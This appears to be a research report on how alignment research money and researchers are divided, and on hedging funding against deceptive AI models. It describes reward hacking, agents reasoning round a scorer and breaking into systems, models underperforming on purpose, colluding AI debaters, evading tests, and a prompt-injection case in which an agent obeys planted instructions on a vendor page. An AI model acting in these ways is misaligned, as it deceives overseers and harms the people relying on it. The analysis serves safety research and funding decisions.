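Some later evidence favours Pope. Models that learn to cheat on their rewards in training can also behave badly in unrelated tasks. But when researchers told models during training that such cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour did not develop, according to CNAS. The researchers prevented it by changing the training, without having to outwit an adversary. Pope's critics can point to the Hugging Face agents, which reasoned about the scorer and looked for a way round it, though only to get a pass.

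If better training were steadily solving the problem, each model should misbehave less than the last. CNAS reported in March 2026 that misbehaviour had fallen in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were especially prone to cheating. Four months later, according to Transformer, OpenAI reported more misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in the model before it.

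## How is alignment research money divided today?

No published budget shows how much alignment research money would still be useful if models were deceptive. The laboratories keep their research budgets private, and most funders don't report their grants by research area. The best substitute is to count researchers and sort them by the kind of evidence their work relies on. Two counts from 2025 put the share of researchers whose work could still reveal something about a deceptive model between a quarter and three fifths. That share falls to about a twentieth if interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, fails on models that are trying to hide something.

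### Two counts of researchers

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 papers and posts into some 70 research areas. For most areas it estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two people who work half-time as one. The estimates are rough, since the team spent about two hours on each area and says it has no special expertise in most of them. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the organisations listed, found that the studio's entry cited three papers under titles that didn't exist, and the team corrected them.

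*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts by organisation instead, and estimates 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation is assigned to a single category, which puts 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in the safety of language models, 11 in AI control and 190 in "miscellaneous". AI control is research on getting useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developer.

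The midpoints of Arb Research's ranges add up to about 2,500 FTEs, four times the total from the organisation count. This is partly because Arb Research can count the same person under several areas, and partly because it includes more than 500 people at the laboratories who adjust models' behaviour through training. The organisation count mostly leaves these people out. It lists only 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and its author accepts that these figures may be too low.

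### The sorting rule

A project counts as informative if trying it on a capable model that knows about the test and wants to pass would still help researchers learn about the model's aims or limit the harm it could do.

Rewarding a model for good answers fails this test, because a deceptive model would also give good answers. Measuring what a model can do also fails, because the model could underperform on purpose. Interpretability passes because its evidence comes from inside the model, which is probably harder to fake than an answer. Control passes because it assumes from the start that the model is hostile. Theory and mathematical proof pass because they don't depend on how any particular model behaves.

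The table applies the rule to Arb Research's areas and adds up Arb's estimates. It leaves out a few areas, such as AI debate, that have no estimate.

| Kind of work | Still informative? | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes | 384–934 |
| Control | Yes | 5–50 |
| Theory, proof and safer designs | Yes | 26–188 |
| Tests for deception, hidden abilities and awareness of testing | Doubtful | 101–270 |
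| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Doubtful | 10–100 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | Doubtful | 20–100 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | Doubtful | 20–80 |
| Filters and monitors around models in use | Doubtful | 100 or more |
| Other evaluations and attacks on models | No | 260–420 or more |
| Other research on training, data and values | No | 216–630 |
| Adjusting behaviour through training at the laboratories | No | 500 or more |

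The doubtful rows could fit either category. Tests for deception catch a model that deceives badly, but a skilled deceiver would pass them. Monitoring written reasoning works as long as models reason openly, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Removing dangerous knowledge limits what a model can do whatever its aims, but developers often check the removal by questioning the model, which could pretend to have forgotten. Filters also work whatever the model's motive, though they are mostly designed to stop people who trick a model into misbehaving. How well one AI model can check another depends largely on whether they share blind spots.

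Arb Research's labels give a partial check on the rule. For many areas, Arb guesses how hard the alignment problem would have to be for the work to matter. It labels 14 areas "worst-case", which covers models that seek power and deceive from the outset. Under the rule, ten of these count as informative and three as doubtful. The remaining area, testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers, fails the rule because a deceptive model could hide the ability.

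Conversely, Arb Research thinks two interpretability areas, with 70 to 200 FTEs between them, aim only at problems of average difficulty. The rule counts both as informative because they examine a model's internal activity, though their researchers may not have deception in mind.

### A range, and what it depends on

The shares below use the midpoint of each of Arb Research's ranges and treat "100 or more" as 100 and "500 or more" as 500. In the organisation count, the doubtful group is the 190 miscellaneous FTEs, whose work is unclear from the categories, and the 19 at Apollo Research.

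| Work that counts as informative | Share of Arb Research's FTEs | Share of FTEs by organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Control, theory and proof only | 5% | 4% |
| Those and interpretability | 32% | 24% |
| Those, interpretability and the doubtful cases | 50% | 59% |

Leaving out the laboratories' 500 training staff, whose work may help the product as much as safety, raises the shares in the middle column to 7%, 40% and 62%. Moving the two disputed interpretability areas out of the informative group lowers the 32% to 26%.

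The most important choice is whether to trust interpretability. Arb Research lists several critiques of it, including one titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. It also lists a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, and said it was giving them lower priority. Neither the critiques nor the update shows that interpretability can't detect deception. But anyone who thinks a third of the field's effort already goes to hedging against deception is relying mostly on methods that might not work on a deceptive model.

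Arb Research's 32% is probably too high for another reason. Arb divides interpretability into 14 overlapping areas, two of which list the same ten people, so it is likely to double-count interpretability researchers more often than others. The organisation count avoids this problem, but it wrongly treats everyone it lists at Anthropic as an interpretability researcher.

A research area's share of the money can differ from its share of the researchers. A team that trains large models may spend more on computing in a month than a mathematician costs in a year. If so, theory and proof receive a smaller share of the money than of the researchers.

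### What the funders say

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates how much each of the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Some money appears in more than one row because funders give through each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks, including technical AI safety, security and training new people |
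| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Defences against biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors, with its own fund for advanced AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
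| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Restricting AI, and examples of its positive use |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | Grants that a panel of evaluators recommends |

The table shows the money available for AI safety in a broad sense, most of which isn't for alignment research. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general. The closest figure for research is $351 million in 2025, but that also includes computer security and training.

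Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected giving, so its staff's view of deceptive models probably matters more than anyone else's. The other rows are less independent than they look, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round and has also put money into Lightcone Commons.

One figure divides grants by research area, but it is old and second-hand. According to a forum post cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), Open Philanthropy made $28 million of technical AI safety grants in 2024, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most evaluations fail the sorting rule. If all of these did, at most $9 million of that year's grants would have been informative about a deceptive model, but if some tested for deception, that maximum would be higher.

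Calls for proposals are harder to sort, because funders usually announce the total and the topics but not how the money is split among them. Arb Research lists Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which offered $40 million across 21 research areas. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Manifund, nobody has published how much each backer gave.

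The Corrigibility Research Fund, by contrast, supports work on a single problem, how to build AI that lets people correct it. By the end of September 2026, it had paid out about $207,000 through a first grant round that drew more than 100 applications and a separate set of prizes for existing work. That is about 0.02% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in the year.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

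The laboratories probably spend more on alignment than all philanthropists combined, but outsiders can only estimate that spending from staff numbers. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of the five large laboratories it covers, and under 1% at the one with the smallest share. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

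Both figures depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team, and a safety researcher may spend half the week on work that also makes the model more useful. Google DeepMind's published accounts show that it spent £1.3 billion in 2024, but that figure covers all its work and leaves out most of the cost of the Gemini models. A laboratory could double or end its spending on research into deceptive models, and outsiders couldn't tell from its accounts.

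### After the 2026 incidents

In August 2026, after the break-ins by its models, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is nearly four times the number of researchers the organisation count found at the company, and a quarter of the 604 it found in the whole field. Their new work was not alignment research, but the security part would pass the sorting rule because better security limits the damage a model can do whatever its aims. Most of the reliability and privacy work would not pass.

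Some philanthropic money also went towards addressing the kind of failure that had just occurred. SFF announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival laboratories, aimed at risks such as a model escaping its test environment. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded SFF since its founding, will give $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders put in $10 million.

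Coefficient Giving disclosed in September that it was giving Redwood Research, which works on control, more than $70 million over two years. Redwood had 10 FTEs in 2025, according to the organisation count. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, $35 million a year would pay for 70. The grant could multiply the number of people working on control several times over, provided Redwood can find enough researchers. The same month, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations between $200,000 and more than $200 million.

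Much of this growth was already planned and can't be credited to the incidents. An edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from around July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, already forecast $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. None of those figures had changed by November. The forecast for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million, but this reflects a change of method. According to the bulletin's notes, the July figure came from doubling Longview's giving in the first half of the year, whereas the later one was a target from Longview's hiring materials.

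SFF and Lightcone Commons together grew by between $50 million and $70 million more than they had planned in the summer. That is only about 4% of the expected total for the year, and SFF had stopped taking applications for its main round in April. So the incidents may have changed what some of the money is for, but there is little sign that they changed the total.

Governments have often tightened security after an attack, as the United States did after September 2001 and again after a series of insider cases. These examples don't prove that budgets rise mainly after a breach, because people remember them for the attacks that came first, and they don't show that private firms behave the same way. A fair test would compare budget growth at firms that had suffered a breach with growth at similar firms that hadn't. Five or six AI laboratories, most of which had incidents in the same year, are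 too few for that.

There is good reason to expect the pattern, though, because managers can cite a break-in in a budget request but not one that was prevented. Spending more after a breach can be sensible, since the breach is evidence that the defences were worse than people thought. But it directs money to failures that people notice, and a model that successfully deceived its testers would leave no incident to respond to. The Hugging Face attack left plenty of evidence, and the money that followed has gone largely to containing models and inspecting laboratories.

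## Which security budgeting rules carry over to alignment research?

The rules in the earlier sections mostly come from security managers, who buy protection for things that already exist, such as a refinery or a database. A funder of alignment research buys knowledge that might protect AI models nobody has built yet, so some of the rules need changes or stop working.

### How research differs from defence

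Research reduces risk late, if at all. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% in year one and rises by one percentage point a year to 5% in year five. A research project takes three years and then cuts the yearly risk by a tenth. If it starts in year one, it removes a total of 0.9 percentage points of risk in years four and five. If it starts in year three, it finishes too late to remove any. Guards who cut the risk by a tenth would do so from their first day, so a company that hired them only for year five would still remove 0.5 points.

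A research finding may help protect every later model, whereas a guard stops protecting a site when the company stops paying him. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar distinction between protective effort, which wears off, and prevention built into a system, which lasts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In Gan's model, the laboratory should do more of its safety research early because safety knowledge accumulates and lowers every later danger.

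In one of Gan's scenarios, the laboratory uses 5% of its computing for safety and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving more computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received in the period. Gan assumes the 75% figure, and also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level of capability. If the danger continued, later research would be worth more and there would be less reason to hurry.

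Rival laboratories can also use published findings, so a laboratory that counts only its own benefit will spend too little on research. Models can learn from publications too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, drew conclusions about their scorer from a paper.

Research can also change q, the probability that a model is strategically deceptive. Hiring guards rarely changes how many people want to rob a site, but a better training method might produce fewer deceptive models. Halving q is worth as much as halving the damage a deceptive model would do. It is harder to tell whether such research has worked, though, because a model will pass more tests whether it has stopped deceiving or become better at it. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that methods that adjust a model's internal activity could make it a better deceiver if developers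 use them during training.

### Spending on what an opponent could exploit

Security managers prioritize weaknesses an attacker could use, even if nobody has used them yet. This rule mostly carries over to alignment research. A funder who instead ranked research topics by how often today's models go wrong would spend almost everything on visible mistakes.

An online essay, *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*, offers several reasons to give deception higher priority. A deceptive model can gather resources while people trust it, so it may do far more harm. Companies have a commercial reason to fix mistakes that customers notice, but deception may go unnoticed for years. An early model too weak to overpower anyone would probably be caught and corrected unless it hid its aims until it was stronger. The essay concedes that progress on deception is harder to make and to recognise.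 Its original title claimed that researchers should focus mostly on deception, but was changed because the claim was too strong.

One commenter still called the advice "actively harmful". The essay begins with models that pass every check without being aligned, then narrows to models that actively work against people. The commenter argued that when trial and error fails to fix a model, the model usually fits the first description and need not be an adversary.

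That is a good reason to change the rule so that funders give priority to failures that current checks would miss, whatever causes them. The new rule would still favour AI control research, but it would also cover a model that has no intent to deceive and has learned the wrong thing in a way nobody can see.

The commercial argument also affects who should pay, so the best way for a charity to split its money can be very different from the best split for the field. Suppose the field spends 100 units of money and should spend 30 on failures that checks would miss. If laboratories control 80 units and spend 8 this way, a charity with the other 20 should spend all of its money on these failures, and the field would still be 2 units short.

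### Hedging above a break-even probability

In the example of the port, the refinery and the warehouse, the company should hedge fully if the chance of facing an attacker is above 23% and not at all if it is below. A research funder rarely faces an all-or-nothing choice like this, because the first few researchers on a neglected topic probably each learn more than the hundredth researcher on a popular one.

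Suppose a funder spends a share x of the budget on deception-robust research, meaning work that would still be useful if models were deceptive. The remaining 1 − x goes to research that relies on models' behaviour. Three numbers describe how much good each kind of research does:

- a is the value of behavioural research if models are honest
- b is the value of deception-robust research if models are honest
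- c is the value of deception-robust research if models are deceptive

Behavioural research is worth nothing if models are deceptive. Both kinds have square-root returns, which means that four times the money does twice as much good. The expected value of the whole budget is:

(1 − q)[a√(1 − x) + b√x] + qc√x

The funder does best when the last dollar spent on each kind of research adds the same amount, which happens when:

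x/(1 − x) = [((1 − q)b + qc) / ((1 − q)a)]²

Let a = c = 1 and b = 0.4, so that deception-robust research does 40% as much good as behavioural research when models are honest. The second column of the table shows the best share for three values of q. The other columns add a penalty for false reassurance, in case clean test results persuade a developer to release a deceptive model. The penalty is h√(1 − x) if models are deceptive, so it grows with the amount of behavioural research.

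| Probability of deception (q) | Best deception-robust share, no penalty | With a penalty h of 0.5 | With a penalty h of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 20% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 50% | 66% | 89% | 100% |

The penalty has little effect when deception is unlikely but a large effect when deception is as likely as not. If q is 50% and h is 1, the good that behavioural research does if models are honest cancels the harm it does if they are deceptive, so the funder should buy none.

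Unlike the company, this funder should never drop the deception-robust work. Even if q were zero, the best share for that work would be 14%, because it is of some use with honest models and the first dollars do the most good. When q is 5%, the best share is 17%, and only about 3 of those percentage points are due to the risk of deception.

The sharp break-even probability applies again if returns don't diminish. If each dollar did as much good as the one before, a funder without a penalty should spend everything on behavioural research when q is below 37.5% and everything on deception-robust research when it is above. Something similar applies to a project with a large fixed cost, which a funder must fund in full or not at all. For most research budgets, though, the rule must be modified so that the hedge grows gradually with the probability of deception.

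All of these returns are assumptions that nobody has measured. Unless deception is very likely, the most important is b, the usefulness of deception-robust research when models are honest. The next table has no penalty for false reassurance.

| Probability of deception (q) | b = 0 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 17% | 42% |
| 20% | 6% | 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 76% |

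People who disagree about the size of the hedge may therefore agree about deception but disagree about, for example, whether studying a model's internal workings helps fix ordinary mistakes. The latter question is easier to investigate than q, since developers can check whether interpretability has helped them find bugs.

When q is 50%, the value of c matters more. If deception-robust research were only a quarter as useful against deceptive models as the example assumes, the best share would fall from 66% to 30%. Based on the researcher counts described earlier, the present share could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, depending mostly on whether interpretability works against deception, so we can't tell from them whether the field spends too little.

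### Two objections to the hedge

One objection is that nobody knows q. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls the probability of scheming one of the most important questions in judging the risk from misaligned AI. He also assumes that researchers lack strong interpretability tools that could help detect or prevent it. Even a good estimate made on that assumption would therefore be too high if the research succeeded.

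But a funder can do reasonably well without knowing q. Suppose q could be anything from 5% to 50%. In the example without a penalty, a funder who puts 40% into deception-robust research gets at least 96% of the value of the best split for any q in that range (arithmetic). This choice minimizes the largest possible shortfall, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret. Unlike plain minimax, it doesn't make the funder plan only for the worst case.

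The method works less well if false reassurance does serious harm. With a penalty of 1, the best compromise rises to about 72%, and it may fall 15% short of the best split. Learning more about q is then much more valuable.

Gan also applies minimax regret to a regulator who must set the share of computing for safety before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, committing early caused little loss unless safety research also made models more capable. Funders may therefore have as much reason to worry about which projects speed up AI as about the exact value of q.

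The other objection is that no evidence could show the hedge to be unnecessary, because a deceptive model would look honest. Herley makes this complaint about security precautions, and it applies to any funder who treats each test that finds no deception as a sign of better deception. A funder can answer it by saying in advance what result would lead them to reduce the hedge.

Suppose q is 20% and researchers test a new method for detecting deception on a mix of honest models and models that other researchers have secretly trained to deceive. If the method catches 80% of the deceptive models, flags none of the honest ones, and then finds nothing in the developer's real model, q falls to about 5%. The best share for deception-robust research then drops from 30% to 17%. If the method instead misses most of the deceptive test models, this kind of research is less useful than the funder thought.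 With c at 0.25, the best share would be 18%, although the funder might prefer to try a different method. Finding deception in the real model would justify a much larger share.

Planted deception may be easier to catch than deception that develops on its own, so the fall to 5% is probably too optimistic. A funder could allow for this by assuming a lower detection rate. If the method caught only half of real deceivers, a clean result would lower q to about 11%, and the best share would be about 22%.

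### Avoiding a shared weakness

This rule holds almost unchanged, and it is useful even if models never deceive anyone. Suppose a developer's main safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a funder can support one of two new techniques to add to it. The first fails 5% of the time, but only when the main safeguard also fails. The second fails 20% of the time, independently of the main safeguard. Both safeguards would fail together 5% of the time with the first technique and 2% of the time with the second, so a funder who compared only the techniques' individual failure rates would choose the wrong one.

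Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are three of the seven that are relatively cheap to add to current training. All three could fail under the same five conditions, including models becoming strongly deceptive early in training. Combining them therefore gives little extra protection against deception.

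Dung and Mai also list changing a model's internal representations as a technique vulnerable to early deception. They think debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, could expose a deceptive model. They are less clear about a technique in which people break tasks into smaller ones for AI models to do, listing it as safe from deception in their table but writing in the text that it may not be.

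They suggest combining debate with changes to internal representations, because the two have almost no weaknesses in common. For example, debate could fail if the debaters collude, and representation changes could fail if a model becomes deceptive early. But this comparison considers one condition at a time. If the debaters are deceptive and also collude, both could fail together. An adversary would have good reason to do both, so a funder worried about deception should ask which weaknesses one model could exploit at the same time.

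Techniques must also work together in practice. Dung and Mai point out that some techniques assume models learn their skills and aims in the same process, which is not how developers train them now. They therefore see value in keeping techniques in reserve in case conditions change. A reserve technique costs money and may never be useful, so it suits funders who don't need a result from every grant.

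### A design basis threat for models

Funders could write a design basis threat for a deceptive model, as nuclear regulators do for a site's attackers. It would describe what the model can do, what it can access and how well it recognises tests. This rule carries over with changes, because the description goes out of date much faster for models than for nuclear sites.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how long testers need to find and fix every weakness in an AI system. They assume that every unfixed weakness has at least some minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, and that repairs work and last. If there are 1,000 weaknesses and the minimum chance is 1%, their formula shows that 991 rounds are enough for a 95% chance of fixing them all. Doubling the number of weaknesses adds only 69 rounds, but halving the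 minimum chance doubles the number of rounds.

A deceptive model could break the assumption that each round of testing has some chance of finding a given weakness. If the model never shows that weakness during tests, no number of rounds will find it.

The result also depends on a fixed list of possible attacks. When the list keeps growing, for example because models can handle longer conversations, testers may eventually fix each weakness but always have others left to fix. A design basis threat for AI should therefore apply up to a stated level of capability and expire when a model passes it.

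Funders should also write it for future models, since a three-year project has to deal with the models of three years from now. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when an attacker's capability keeps growing, the defender should consider its growth rate as well as its current level. They call estimating that rate their main open problem. Funders have the same difficulty, and a model that underperforms on purpose would look less capable than it is. Planning for the upper end of the estimates is safer, although it means paying for some research too early.

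### Paying testers separately

Testers whose pay depends on the builders have a reason to go easy on them. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive, and a good tester would catch deception half the time. A clean report from that tester lowers the chance to about 5%. If the tester works for the builders and explains away half of what he finds, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%. The rule of paying testers separately therefore carries over to alignment research, although separate pay alone doesn't make a tester independent.

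Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a related problem with chains of AI agents, in which every monitoring agent needs a monitor of its own, without end. They recommend that at least one agent in the chain check its conclusions against an independent source. An outside testing company that relied on the developer's own model to interpret the results would be paid separately but might have the same blind spots.

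Testers also need independent evidence, which METR's reviewers did not have when they assessed Anthropic's risk report. Funders of outside testing should therefore make access to the model a condition of the grant.

Paying testers for each flaw would encourage them to report trivial ones, and paying for each completed test would encourage easy tests. A fixed grant, renewed according to how often the testers catch planted flaws, would avoid both problems. The planted flaws would also provide a measure of the testers' detection rate.

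### Capping spending at 37%

The spending ceiling from Gordon and Loeb's model fails for alignment research, and it is doubtful even for the AI agents that companies use now. Darapaneni and colleagues advise companies to cap spending on controls, such as staff to review actions and automatic cut-offs, at about a third of the harm they expect from their agents' actions. "A programme that spends more is over-insuring," they write.

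Their own example shows how this advice can go wrong. An AI agent that buys factory supplies reads a vendor's web page containing planted instructions to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the next monthly review. Suppose each order should cost $1,000 and this is certain to happen once a month. The company's expected loss is $8,000 a month, so the ceiling on its security spending is about $2,900. A daily review would stop the agent after about two orders and cut the loss to $400. If the review costs $4,000 a month and the company has no cheaper option, paying for it still saves $3,600 a month overall, even though it exceeds the ceiling.

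Darapaneni and colleagues also give a formula for how many of an agent's actions people should review. It assumes that mistakes compound, so each unreviewed action does more harm when fewer actions are reviewed. If the harm from an unreviewed action starts at half the cost of reviewing it, and their other settings are kept, the company should review two thirds of the actions, which costs 53% of the loss it would expect with no review (arithmetic). The 37% ceiling fails here, as in Willemson's exceptions, because reviewing every action removes all the harm. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the numbers in the formula. They also assume that an AI agent "has no interests of its own", which leaves out strategic deception.

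The ceiling also treats the expected loss as given, although a company partly chooses it by deciding what an AI model may do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. When more capable AI comes with wider access to the company's systems, the company may do best to use it less. With numbers chosen to show the effect, Choi's formulas give a best level of use that falls from 3 units to 2 when the AI becomes four times as capable.

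Research also fits the model badly because its benefits are indirect. According to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Gordon and Loeb's model suits independent technical controls but works poorly for spending that makes other spending more effective. Much alignment research works this way. A better way to detect deception may prevent nothing by itself, but a developer can use it to decide which other safeguards to trust.

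The ceiling would hardly limit society's total spending at present. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If people faced that risk over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending was. A 37% ceiling would reduce that to 1.8% of GDP, or about $550 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026.

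*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an even higher figure. In its calculations, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the lowest probabilities of disaster that AI experts suggest. Both results show how much safety would be worth if money could buy it, but not whether the next billion dollars of research would buy much.

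### Deterring the opponent

Deterrence is the least useful of these rules for alignment research, because an attempt may cost an AI model almost nothing.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender can discourage an attacker by finding and fixing weaknesses first, or by repairing the damage sooner after a break-in so that he has less time to profit. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, deterring him costs her too much once his attempts are cheap.

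Faster repair is still worth buying when deterrence isn't. In one of their examples, where effort costs the attacker too little for deterrence to be worthwhile, a defender who can buy only more testing expects a total cost of 6.57, compared with 4.10 for one who can also buy faster repair. The comparable AI research would help developers notice and correct a misbehaving model sooner, but it wouldn't help if the harm were irreversible.

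Deterring a deceptive model may also make its deception more convincing, because a model that expects to be caught behaves well and waits. Deterring a thief doesn't have this drawback, since the goods are safe for as long as the guards stay. The model's good behaviour is still worth having, since it could give researchers time to finish work that takes years. But a developer who took it as evidence of honesty might cut that research just when the model was becoming more capable.
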